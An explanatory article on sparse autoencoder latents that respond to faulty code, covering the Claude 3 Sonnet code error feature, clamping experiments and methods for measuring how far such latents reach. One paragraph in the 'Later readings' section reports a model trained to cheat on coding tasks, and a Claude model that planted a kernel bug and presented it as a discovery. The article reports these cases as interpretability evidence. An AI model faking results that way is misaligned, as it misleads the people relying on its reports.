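# Code error features in sparse autoencoders and how far they generalize

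## Sparse autoencoder latents and the kinds of code error

A code error feature is a unit of a sparse autoencoder that becomes active when a language model reads faulty code. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite the internal activity of a larger model as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction belongs to one unit, and some units respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science or a bug. The best-known code error feature comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. That May, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) described a unit that becomes active on a misspelt variable in Python, C and Scheme, and also on a division by zero.

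Templeton and colleagues call the units of their autoencoder "features". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls them "latents" and keeps "feature" for the concepts that researchers suppose a model represents. This distinction is useful for code errors because a latent labelled "code error" may respond to something narrower, such as an unknown variable name, or something broader, such as anything about to go wrong in a terminal window, and we can't tell which from the label alone.

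### From the residual stream to a latent

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this list and adds it back in. Lieberum and colleagues describe the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, and any single layer usually contributes only a small fraction of it. So if the model has detected by its middle layers that a variable name does not match the parameter one line up, later layers can use that information only if the residual stream contains it, at this token or a nearby one.

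The information in the residual stream is hard to read because the individual numbers mean little by themselves. Work with SAEs rests on two hypotheses about how the model represents this information. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of its activations. The superposition hypothesis adds that there are more such directions than the space has dimensions, which is possible if the directions are only nearly at right angles to each other. If both are right, the residual stream at any one token is a sum of a few meaningful directions from a very large set, and SAEs are used to try to recover that set.

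An SAE attempts this in two steps. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the residual stream at one token, a vector with $D$ entries. (Templeton and colleagues first rescale it so that its average squared length is $D$.) The first step, the encoder, computes an activation for every latent $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

The product is large when $\mathbf{x}$ points the same way as the latent's row of encoder weights. The bias $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ shifts the result up or down, and ReLU replaces any negative number by zero, so a latent is either silent or positive. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the stream from the latents that are active:

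$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

Here $F$ is the number of latents, and the columns $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ are the directions that make up the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{D} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\|_2$$

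The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes latent activity, which favors explaining each token with few latents, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The objective doesn't specify which concepts the latents should represent. A latent for code errors appears only if such a direction helps reconstruct the stream with little latent activity, and the latents that result may not divide faulty code the way programmers do.

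As a toy example, suppose the stream has only two entries and the SAE has a single latent. The latent's encoder row and decoder column are both (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The encoder bias is −1, the decoder bias is zero, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If the stream at some token is (3, 4), the encoder computes 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 4, so the latent fires with activation 4. The decoder returns 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2), which falls short of the stream by (0.6, 0.8). The squared length of this error is 1, so the loss at this token is 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4.

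At the next token the stream is (4, −3). The encoder computes 2.4 − 2.4 − 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the latent does not fire. The reconstruction is (0, 0) and the loss is 25. Reconstructing such a token would take another latent, such as one pointing along (0.8, −0.6). Suppose that (3, 4) came from a misspelt variable and (4, −3) from a correct one. Someone who looked at where the first latent fires might then label it "typo in code". A person or another model always assigns labels this way, by reading examples after training.

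The penalty includes the length of the decoder column so that rescaling the weights cannot lower it. If we halve the encoder row and bias in the toy case and double the decoder column, the activation drops from 4 to 2 but the reconstruction stays the same. The length factor keeps the penalty at 2 × 2 = 4, whereas without it the penalty would halve with no gain in sparsity. For the same reason, Templeton and colleagues report a latent's activation multiplied by the length of its decoder column as the activation of that latent.

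Later dictionaries change both the encoder and the penalty. Lieberum and colleagues replace ReLU by a function called JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$, sets everything below it to zero and leaves everything above it unchanged. Their penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

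The usual measure of a dictionary's sparsity is L0, the average of $\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$ over tokens. The change from ReLU to JumpReLU affects comparisons between error latents. A ReLU latent fires on any positive match, however faint, while a JumpReLU latent outputs zero when the match is that faint. Saying that a latent fired on a snippet is therefore a slightly weaker claim for Claude's latents, which use ReLU, than for those in the Gemma models, which use JumpReLU.

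### The dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs of different sizes on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract concepts there, and the residual stream because it takes less compute to work with than the larger inner layers. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the latents miss up to 35% of it. The researchers counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over ten million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves the largest with about 12 million live latents out of 34 million. The model is proprietary, so outside researchers cannot run new snippets through it.

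Anyone can do that with the open dictionaries. The main release of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open models. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers the five sizes of Gemma 3. It keeps the JumpReLU encoder, steers training towards a chosen L0, and includes a second version of every SAE for the chat-tuned form of each model. It also uses a Matryoshka loss, which trains several nested dictionaries of increasing width inside one SAE. The suite has over a trillion trained parameters, according to Google DeepMind's public announcement of 19 December 2025, also titled *Gemma Scope 2*.

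Two groups have published dictionaries for Meta's Llama models. Llama Scope consists of 256 SAEs covering every layer and sublayer of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which uses it alongside Gemma Scope 2, lists Llama Scope's widths as 32,000 and 128,000. The interpretability company Goodfire trained one SAE per model, each at a single layer. Its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (January 2025) gives an L0 of 91 for the 8B model and 121 for the 70B model, but no dictionary sizes. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports 65,536 latents for the 70B dictionary, 61,521 of which came with a ready-made description. Goodfire removed what it calls toxic features from the published file before release.

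| Dictionary | Model | Layers (residual stream) | Number of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | middle layer | 1,048,576; 4,194,304; 33,554,432 |
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2 2B | all 26 | about 16,000 and 65,000; 1 million at three layers |
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2 9B | all 42 | about 16,000 and 131,000; 1 million at three layers |
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | 10, 22 and 34 | about 131,000 |
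| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | all | about 16,000 and 262,000; up to 1 million at four layers per model |
| Llama Scope, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B (base) | all | about 32,000 and 128,000 |
| Goodfire, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B (chat-tuned) | 19 | not given in the announcement |
| Goodfire, 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B (chat-tuned) | 50 | 65,536 |

The largest dictionary for Claude has 2,048 times as many latents as the smallest ones for Gemma. Size affects how broad an error latent is, because a large dictionary may have several narrow latents in place of a small dictionary's single broad one.

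The training text also differs. Lieberum and colleagues used the kind of text on which Google pretrains its models, whereas Goodfire used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Goodfire had earlier found, in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, that dictionaries trained on web text for Llama 3 8B carried over less well to chat. An SAE can learn to represent only the faulty code in its training text, and code pasted into a chatbot probably contains a different mix of bugs from code on web pages. If an error latent in one dictionary looks broader than its counterpart in another, the difference could therefore come from the model, the layer, the width or the training text.

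### Five ways to break a function

"Code error" is a loose term. The Python function below correctly returns the last item of a list. Python counts positions from zero, so the last of three items is at position 2.

```python
def last(items):
    return items[len(items) - 1]
```

The function returns 9 when called on the list [4, 7, 9]. Changing a few characters in the second line can produce any of the five kinds of error.

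| Kind | Second line | What is wrong | Result of `last([4, 7, 9])` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | `return items[len(items) - 1` | The closing bracket is missing, so the parser rejects the code | Nothing runs |
| Name error | `return itmes[len(items) - 1]` | Nobody defined `itmes` | Stops with a NameError |
| Type error | `return items[len(items) - "1"]` | Python does not allow subtracting a piece of text from a number | Stops with a TypeError |
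| Runtime failure | `return items[len(items)]` | The list has no position 3 | Stops with an IndexError |
| Logical error | `return items[len(items) - 2]` | The line picks the wrong item | Returns 7, with no message |

These kinds of error differ in how much context a reader needs to spot them. The missing bracket is visible from the line alone, and a reader can find the misspelling by comparing the line with the parameter list above it. The line with the logical error is valid code for fetching the second-to-last item, and only the function's name indicates that the programmer wanted something else. A model reads code without running it, so a latent that fires on the logical error would have to draw on some estimate of what the programmer meant.

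The scheme also sorts errors both by what is wrong and by when the error appears. In Python, name errors and type errors appear while the program runs, so by timing alone they would count as runtime failures. The convenient rule is to sort by the fault first and reserve "runtime failure" for code whose names and types are correct but which still stops, for example because of an out-of-range list index or a division by zero.

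Timing depends on the language in any case. Here is the same misspelling in C, where the programmer has to pass the length `n` separately:

```c
int last(int items[], int n) {
    return itmes[n - 1];
}
```

A C compiler reports that `itmes` is undeclared and produces no program. Python accepts the faulty function definition and fails only when the function is called, so the mistake goes unnoticed if nobody ever calls it. In the Python example from Templeton and colleagues, the interpreter accepts an adding function that contains the name `rihgt` and raises a NameError only at the call `add(1, 2)`. The same typo is therefore a compile-time error in C and a runtime error in Python. It isn't a syntax error in either language, because the grammar requires only a name before the square bracket, and `itmes` is a well-formed name.

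Other errors in the table also change category between languages. JavaScript converts the text "1" into a number before subtracting, so the equivalent of the type error returns the right answer and is arguably no error. Reading one position past the end of an array stops a Python program, but the C standard leaves the outcome undefined. A C program may return whatever is in memory there, which makes the mistake look like a logical error from outside. A comparison between languages therefore has to hold fixed either the fault in the text or the symptom when the program runs. Comparing misspelt variables holds the fault fixed. A latent that fires on them in both C and Python cannot merely be tracking code that the parser will reject, since neither language's parser rejects them.

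For any latent with "error" in its label, we need to test whether it fires on the same fault in several programming languages and whether it fires on several kinds of fault within one language. A latent can do either without the other. For example, a latent that responds to undefined names in Python, C and Scheme, and to nothing else, detects only undefined names. A latent that responds to all five kinds of fault in the table, but only in Python, would miss bugs in a C program.

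## The code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

The code error feature is labeled 1M/1013764 because it is latent number 1,013,764 in the smallest of the three Claude dictionaries, which has about a million latents. Templeton and colleagues studied the chat-tuned version of the model. They looked for latents that respond to code because code allows exact statements, such as whether a variable is defined or what a function does when run. Their paper came out in May 2024 but reached the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026, so a recent date on a copy does not mean the evidence is recent.

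The researchers first ran short snippets through the model, each testing a narrower explanation that the previous ones had left open. They then read passages of training text on which the feature fires, and finally clamped the feature to see how the model's output changed.

### A misspelt variable in three languages and in English

The starting point is a session at Python's interactive prompt, where Python runs each entry as soon as the user has typed it:

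```
>>> def add(left, right):
...     return left + rihgt
...
>>> add(1, 2)
```

The latent fires "almost continuously" once the model reaches `rihgt`. Templeton and colleagues show this by shading each token from white (no activation) to orange (the strongest activation), without giving activation values. "Almost continuously" suggests that the latent keeps firing after the misspelt name. That would make sense if it carried the information that the code above is broken, because the model needs this information several tokens later to predict what `add(1, 2)` will print. There would be no reason for a latent that only recognized an odd string of letters to keep firing.

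Based on this snippet alone, the latent might respond to something specific to Python, the letters "rihgt", any spelling mistake, any undefined name, or any code that will fail. To test whether it was specific to Python, Templeton and colleagues put the same typo into C and Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, and the latent fired on both. In the C version, the user displays the source file in a terminal and then starts the compiler. In the Scheme version, the user defines the function at a prompt and calls it.

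The three languages look quite different. In C, every parameter has a declared type, and in Scheme, the plus sign comes before the two values being added. So the latent can't depend on Python's notation or on the wording of Python's error messages. But the snippets have a lot in common. Each contains a two-argument adding function with parameters called `left` and `right`, the same five wrong letters, and a terminal session in which the user runs or compiles the code. With these snippets, Templeton and colleagues showed only that the latent fires on one particular mistake in three languages.

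Because the letters are the same each time, the latent could be responding to them alone. In the control prompt, a user asks a chatbot to simplify walking directions that include "turn rihgt". The latent does not fire on this request, and Templeton and colleagues found the same for typos in English prose generally, though they don't report how many they tried. This rules out the letter string as the cause, and it also rules out a general typo detector. Templeton and colleagues conclude only that the latent has "some specificity to code contexts".

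That caution is warranted, because the English control differs from the code example in several ways. It is a chat request written in prose rather than a terminal session containing code. The typo is in an ordinary word rather than a name that has to match a definition elsewhere. It also does less harm, since a person can still follow the directions, while Python can't run the function. Any of these differences could explain why the latent didn't activate.

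A tighter control would keep the Python session and make the typo harmless. One could put it in a comment, such as `# adds left and rihgt`, or misspell the parameter in the same way in both places:

```
>>> def add(left, rihgt):
...     return left + rihgt
```

This function runs without error, so a latent for typos in code should fire on it and a latent for faulty code should not. Templeton and colleagues report neither variant. They also give no activations for the correctly spelt function, although the correct tokens before `rihgt` serve as a partial control if the latent starts firing only at the typo.

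### Division by zero and a negative count

The results so far fit both "typo in code" and "undefined name", since a misspelt variable is both. But the latent also fires on `1 / 0` typed at a Python prompt, which contains no names and is an error only because the divisor is zero. The latent therefore responds to more than misspelt or undefined names.

It is unclear how much the model had to compute in this case. Division by zero is a common example in programming tutorials, so a model could have learned to associate the characters `1 / 0` with an error without representing what division does. Such an association would be harder to learn for a variable that reaches zero a few lines before the program divides by it.

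The last snippet is the most interesting of the set. It defines a function that prints a message `n` times:

```python
def repeat(message, n):
    for _ in range(n):
        print(message)
```

The user then calls `repeat("hello", -1)`, and the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues classify this as invalid input in a function call, but Python raises no error. `range(-1)` is empty, so the loop body never runs and the function prints nothing. Of the snippets they tested, this is the closest to a bug that doesn't cause a crash.

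Calling `repeat` with `n` set to −1 is still quite different from a logical error like the `last` function that returns the wrong item. `repeat` arguably does exactly what it should, since there is no better way to print something minus one times. The caller's choice of argument is odd, and noticing this requires connecting the value −1 to the role of `n` as a count.

The latent may fire on this call because it responds to input that makes no sense, whether or not the input causes an error. Or the model may have wrongly expected an error message, an understandable mistake since many functions reject negative counts. The model's prediction for the next line would help to decide between these explanations, but Templeton and colleagues don't report it.

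### What the latent fires on in training text

Snippets written for a test can only cover the errors that somebody thought of. Templeton and colleagues therefore also looked through the dataset passages on which the latent fires, and found seven kinds of case:

- array overflow
- asserting something provably false, such as `1==2`
- calling a function with a string in place of an integer
- division by zero
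- adding a string to an integer
- writing to a null pointer (a memory address that no program may write to)
- exiting with a nonzero error code

The published cases include name errors, type errors and runtime failures. The undefined name `rihgt` is a name error. Passing a string in place of an integer and adding a string to an integer are type errors. Array overflow, division by zero and null pointer access are runtime failures, at least where the language or the operating system catches them.

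The two remaining items are not clearly mistakes. Well-written scripts end with `exit 1` on purpose to signal failure to the program that started them. A false assertion may also be a deliberate way to stop a program at a point it should never reach.

The list doesn't name syntax errors or off-by-one mistakes, and no entry covers code that runs to the end but returns a wrong value. An index that is one too high can cause an array overflow, which is on the list, but so can many other mistakes. These gaps don't show that the latent fails to activate on such code, because the list comes from browsing, and Templeton and colleagues do not report how many passages they read or how often each kind of error appeared.

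The web version of the paper also shows eight short excerpts from the passages that activate the latent most strongly. The excerpts are unlabeled, so the languages in the table are inferred from the notation.

| What the excerpt contains | Apparent setting | Wording that gives the failure away |
|---|---|---|
| A function that calls something undefined | Lua prompt | `thisFunctionCrashes`, `undefinedVariable` |
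| A request to a site with a bad security certificate, in a block that catches the error | Python | `wrong.host.badssl.com` |
| A macro that divides 1 by 0 | a Lisp dialect | `macro-error` |
| An import of a module that doesn't exist, then a check for the exception | a BASIC dialect | `notAValidPythonModule`, `badmod` |
| A call to a made-up method | C++ template | `hahahaICrash` |
| A script with the line `exit 1` | chat log | none |
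| A write to address zero | C-like code in a discussion | `unsafe`, `0xDEAD` |
| A loop that repeats until 0 equals 1 | end of a forum message | none |

These excerpts extend the range of languages well beyond Python, C and Scheme. None of the eight looks like a bug that somebody overlooked. In most of them, the writer made something fail on purpose and named it accordingly. The Python and BASIC excerpts also contain code that handles the failure, so they may be entirely correct as programs. For these excerpts, the label "code error" is better read as "something here is going to fail" than as "the programmer made a mistake".

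The strongest excerpts contain names like `thisFunctionCrashes` and `hahahaICrash`, which even someone who can't program could recognize as signs of trouble. These excerpts are therefore weak evidence that the latent depends on any analysis of the code. The `rihgt` snippets are better evidence because they don't explicitly mention a failure, so the model has to compare one name with another.

It is also unclear how well the label fits when the latent fires weakly. For four other latents, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, Templeton and colleagues found that the labels matched the text less well at weaker activations. The bridge latent, for example, fired weakly on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. If the error latent behaves the same way, ordinary bugs might activate it only weakly, as might passages that have little to do with errors.

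### What happens when the latent is clamped

Firing patterns establish what a latent goes along with. They don't establish whether the model uses it. Templeton and colleagues therefore clamped the latent to multiples of its maximum activation and let the model continue the text. In the notation used above for the decoder, clamping latent $i$ to a value $c$ shifts the residual stream at a token by

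$$\Delta\mathbf{x} = \left(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

if everything else in the stream stays as it was.

The toy latent from the previous section illustrates how much clamping can change the stream. Its direction was (0.6, 0.8), and its activation was 4 when the stream was (3, 4). Suppose 4 is its maximum activation. Clamping it to 3 times its maximum at a token where it is silent adds 12 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7.2, 9.6) to the stream. Clamping it to −5 times its maximum at the token where it fires changes its activation from 4 to −20. This adds −24 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−14.4, −19.2) to the stream, moving it from (3, 4) to (−11.4, −15.2).

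A ReLU latent never goes below zero by itself, and clamping it to zero is enough to switch it off. Clamping it to −5 times its maximum also pushes the residual stream far in the opposite direction, possibly into a state that no ordinary text would cause.

The first clamping experiment used a correct version of the `add` function, followed by the call `add(1, 2)`, for which Python would print 3. With the latent clamped to 3 times its maximum, the model wrote an error report ending in a TypeError that falsely claimed Python cannot add two integers. The report also placed the error in a file called `add.py`, although the user had typed the function at the prompt and no file existed. The invented file path included a real person's name, which Templeton and colleagues removed before publication. The output reads like a generic error report loosely adapted to the function, and it gives no sign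 that the model had found a fault in the code.

The result is still good evidence that the label is roughly right. Templeton and colleagues chose the label by looking at text where the latent fires, and it predicted the kind of change that followed when they forced the latent on in code that contains no error.

The opposite test used the earlier function containing `rihgt`. Without clamping, the model correctly predicts a NameError. With the latent clamped to −5 times its maximum, it predicts 3, the output the function would give without the bug.

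Both results fit the idea that the latent represents faulty code, but they fit equally well with the idea that it represents an upcoming error message. A language model predicts the next piece of text, and in a terminal session that prediction depends heavily on whether an error report or a normal result comes next. If clamping raises the predicted probability of an error report enough, the model will write one even if it doesn't represent a fault in the code. When clamping lowers that probability far enough, the model will write the sum, which is the next most likely output. The `repeat` snippet is some evidence against the second idea because no error message follows it, but only if the model predicted that none would.

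In a third experiment, Templeton and colleagues added another `>>>` to the end of the prompt with the faulty function, so that the model would next write a new line of code instead of the output of the call. With the latent again at −5 times its maximum, the model rewrote the function with `right` spelt correctly. The latent therefore affects the code the model writes as well as the output it predicts, which is more than one would expect from a latent that only signals an upcoming error message.

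The model's retyping of the function is a strange result if the latent represents the presence of a bug. Pushing the latent far below zero should then make the model treat the function as correct, and a correct function doesn't need retyping. Perhaps the model simply continued with error-free text, and a correct version of the function already in view was an easy example. Templeton and colleagues call the result "somewhat delicate" because it depends on details of the prompt, but they take the fact that it occurs at all as a sign of a deep connection between the latent and the model's understanding of bugs. A single transcript is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially when rewording the prompt might change the result.

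### Missing counts and closer controls

Templeton and colleagues published no rates for this latent. The faulty snippets they ran through the model contain three distinct faults: the misspelt name, the division by zero and the negative count. They print one transcript per clamping setting, so a reader can't tell how often the invented TypeError would appear in correct programs. Clamping an unrelated latent equally hard would be a useful comparison, since a large enough change to the activations in almost any direction may disrupt the model's predictions.

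"Scaling Monosemanticity" measured specificity for the Golden Gate Bridge feature and three other straightforward features by having Claude 3 Opus grade roughly a thousand activations of each. The paper treated more abstract features as harder to assess quantitatively, and the code error feature was not graded this way. The paper had no general method for measuring sensitivity.

The same paper contains more closely matched controls for a different latent, 1M/697189, which responds to functions that add. It fires on the name `bar` when `bar` adds its two arguments, but not when `bar` multiplies them. The two snippets are almost identical, so the language, the layout and the function's name cannot explain the difference. Templeton and colleagues then defined `bar` so that it only calls another function. The latent fires if that other function adds, but not if it multiplies.

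The addition latent was also among the ten with the strongest influence on the model's output when the model had to compute the result of code that adds. Clamping it to 5 times its maximum made the model output 3 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2, with an explanation that the function computes a sum. The code error latent has not passed a comparably close test. Such a test would need a pair of snippets that differ only in the error, and preferably several such pairs for each kind of error.

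Templeton and colleagues conclude that 1M/1013764 "represents a broad variety of errors in code", but they add in a note that they have not shown it to cover all forms of error and that they suspect there are many features for different kinds. If there are many error latents, this one fires on only some kinds of faulty code, and nobody has determined exactly which. Neighbouring latents may respond to the syntax errors and wrong results missing from the list. The same paper reports separate latents for security vulnerabilities and for backdoors in code, which fits that suspicion, since a vulnerability is often a bug too. It is also an open question whether the error latent has a counterpart in the two larger Claude dictionaries.

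### Later readings of bugs in Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic studied bugs again with a different method and a much newer model. Its announcement, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that the word "ERROR" appears in Claude's internal activity when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out. The accompanying paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce et al., 2026), includes the bug among six example prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

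The method is called the Jacobian lens, and it needs no sparse autoencoder. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the residual stream at one token affects the final layer's residual stream, both at that token and at all later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts:

$$\mathbf{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

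Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. To read a layer, one multiplies its stream by $\mathbf{J}_\ell$ and then applies the model's usual last step, which turns a final-layer stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the current activity would, on average, make the model more likely to produce at some point from there on.

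The direction for "ERROR" thus already has a label, whereas somebody had to read examples to name 1M/1013764. But the label refers to a disposition to write the word "ERROR", which a model could have because it has detected a fault or merely because it expects an error message in the next few lines. The clamping experiments raised the same problem.

The lens also distinguishes bugs only coarsely. Gurnee and colleagues point out that it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. An undefined name and a division by zero could both appear as "ERROR", and the readout would then not show whether the model represents them the same way. One example among six prompts is also not enough to estimate a rate.

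One also could not estimate how many bugs a model detects by counting how often "ERROR" appears in the readout. In one experiment, the word "adjective" appeared in the readout when the model was asked which part of speech would come next, but not when it only had to supply the next word, even though it supplied an adjective. In another, researchers inserted a French sentence into a Spanish passage and replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model still reported that the passage switched languages. A model may therefore use a property of the text without the corresponding word appearing, or not rely on the word when it does appear. The same could hold for bugs, and whether "ERROR" appears might well depend on what the user asks Claude to do with the code.

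Some other findings involving code concern Claude's own conduct. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" ranked high in the lens output at the start of the model's answers, and almost never did so in a comparison model without that training. They also describe a session in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in an operating system kernel, failed, and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" where the model changed course and "fake" on the verb it used to announce adding the bug. The lens picked up the deception in both cases, but this doesn't show whether Claude represents a fault in code that someone else wrote.

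## How to test what a latent covers

The passages on which an error latent fires most strongly are evidence of what it responds to, but they don't show how much faulty code it covers. Suppose one latent fires on every undefined name and another fires on only half of them. The twenty strongest passages for either latent would all contain undefined names, so reading them wouldn't distinguish the two. The names that the second latent misses wouldn't appear in a list of its strongest passages, however long the list was. Counting them requires text chosen without looking at where the latent fires.

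### Specificity and sensitivity

Activating passages do allow a measurement of specificity. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade how well each activation matched a description of the latent:

| Grade | Relation between the description and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout the passage |
| 1 | Related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the activating token |
| 2 | Loosely related to the activating token, or related to the text near it |
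| 3 | Cleanly identifies the activating text |

The strongest activations of all four graded latents matched their descriptions well. But only tokens where the latent fired were graded, so a latent that fired on one typo in a million, and on nothing else, would get a 3 each time. Activations on logical errors in code are also harder to grade than activations on bridges, because the grading model has to find the error itself. If it misses the error, it will give a 0 to a correct activation.

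Templeton and colleagues say they found sensitivity harder to test, for two reasons. First, it is hard to produce text about a concept without bias. For example, a model asked for buggy code may mostly write the bugs that tutorials mention. Second, a latent may represent something narrower than its examples suggest, in which case text chosen to fit the description won't activate it. They made only a basic check, on the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

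Two months later, in July 2024, Turner, Jermyn and Batson published *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, a note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 existing snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10 for relevance to each concept, instead of having a model write new text about it. The bridge appeared too rarely for its latent to be tested. The other three latents mostly failed to fire on snippets where their concept was plainly present. For example, the brain science latent did not fire anywhere in a passage on the growth of nerve fibers that Claude had rated 10.

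Other latents covered some of the missed snippets, and the researchers concluded that the sensitivity of one latent does not show how well the whole dictionary captures a concept. The note did not include the code error feature, 1M/1013764, but the same caution applies. If that feature did not activate on most syntax errors, Claude could still represent them through other latents.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested latents without using descriptions of them. They showed a language model fifteen short passages that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that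 fired on at most a fifth. Human readers rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its activating passages, compared with 83% for real activating passages, which suggests that the failures were not due to poor imitations.

This method may miss error latents that depend on distant context. Tian and colleagues cut each passage to ten tokens on either side of the activating token and dropped a latent if more than a tenth of its shortened passages no longer activated it. A latent that compares a variable with a parameter list thirty tokens earlier would probably have been dropped. After this filter and a minimum activation requirement, 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled latents remained.

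The method is also limited because it measures sensitivity only to what the activating passages have in common. A latent that fires on all undefined names and nothing else would get a perfect score, even if it were labeled as covering every kind of code error. To find out whether it covers other kinds, the tester has to start from a list of errors compiled independently of the latent.

### Automatic labels

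For most latents in open dictionaries, the only available description comes from a language model that read passages that activate the latent. The public website Neuronpedia stores these descriptions with activation data. A label there such as "errors in code" is a reasonable starting guess, but it is often too broad.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains how a latent's description can be too broad, using the example of a latent that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears only in that position in the dataset, the description will probably mention "Tom" and leave out the condition. In a check they call informal, the researchers had language models turn some of their descriptions into search patterns and compared the matches with the actual activations. About half of the descriptions were nearly perfect, and the rest matched too much text,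 to varying degrees.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports on a latent that Neuronpedia described as responding to web development instructions. Text written from that description did not activate the latent at all, because it responded to Dart code. An error latent that fires only on Python could easily get a label that doesn't mention Python.

Labels that are too broad can also score well. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) examines a latent for the expression "under someone's belt" that had been labeled "belt". The label scored well on existing text, where strong activations tended to involve belts, but poorly on new sentences about belts written by a model. "Code error" could likewise be too broad a label for a latent that fires only on undefined names.

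Two larger measurements give some idea of how common poor labels are. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a model predict from stored Neuronpedia labels where latents of Llama 3.1 8B would fire. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was only 0.43. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three experts each sort by hand around a hundred of the 16,384 latents in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, then used a classifier to extend the judgments to the rest. Between 45% and 51% of the latents were judged well explained.

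Kim and colleagues also tried a rule that used only automatic scores. They compared its results with 233 reference labels that one of the researchers had assigned with help from a language model. Among the latents labeled as firing without any coherent pattern, the rule accepted 58% as well explained. The researchers note that the labels are not independent ground truth.

The scores in that study measure how well a description separates activating text from randomly chosen text. This test is much too easy for an error latent because most random text isn't code, so a scoring model given the label "code error" can do well just by recognizing code. A more informative test uses correct code for comparison, preferably code that is almost identical to the faulty version.

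*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) recommends working with activations directly, because choices made while generating a latent's description can affect the description's score. Someone testing what an error latent covers can do the same by choosing code snippets and recording the latent's activations on them, so that its label doesn't affect the result.

### Building the grid

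The test uses minimal pairs, each with a correct snippet and a version that differs only in the error. The function `last`, which returns the final item of a list, provides five Python pairs, one for each kind of error. Translating them into other languages gives a grid with a row for each language and a column for each kind of error. Each cell needs pairs from many different functions, because a latent that seems to cover a cell might only be responding to something about `last`.

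*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) used pairs of this sort in one language, matching buggy Java functions with their patched versions. The researchers ranked latents by the average absolute difference in activation between the two versions. This ranks a latent that fires more on the patched code as high as one that fires more on the buggy code, so a test of coverage has to take the direction of the difference into account.

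A latent should also be tested on different pairs from those used to find it. If a coin toss decided which version of each pair activated a latent more strongly, about 16 latents in a dictionary of 16,384 would activate more strongly on the faulty version in all of the first ten pairs (16,384 / 2¹⁰ = 16). On ten new pairs, each of those latents would do so about five times.

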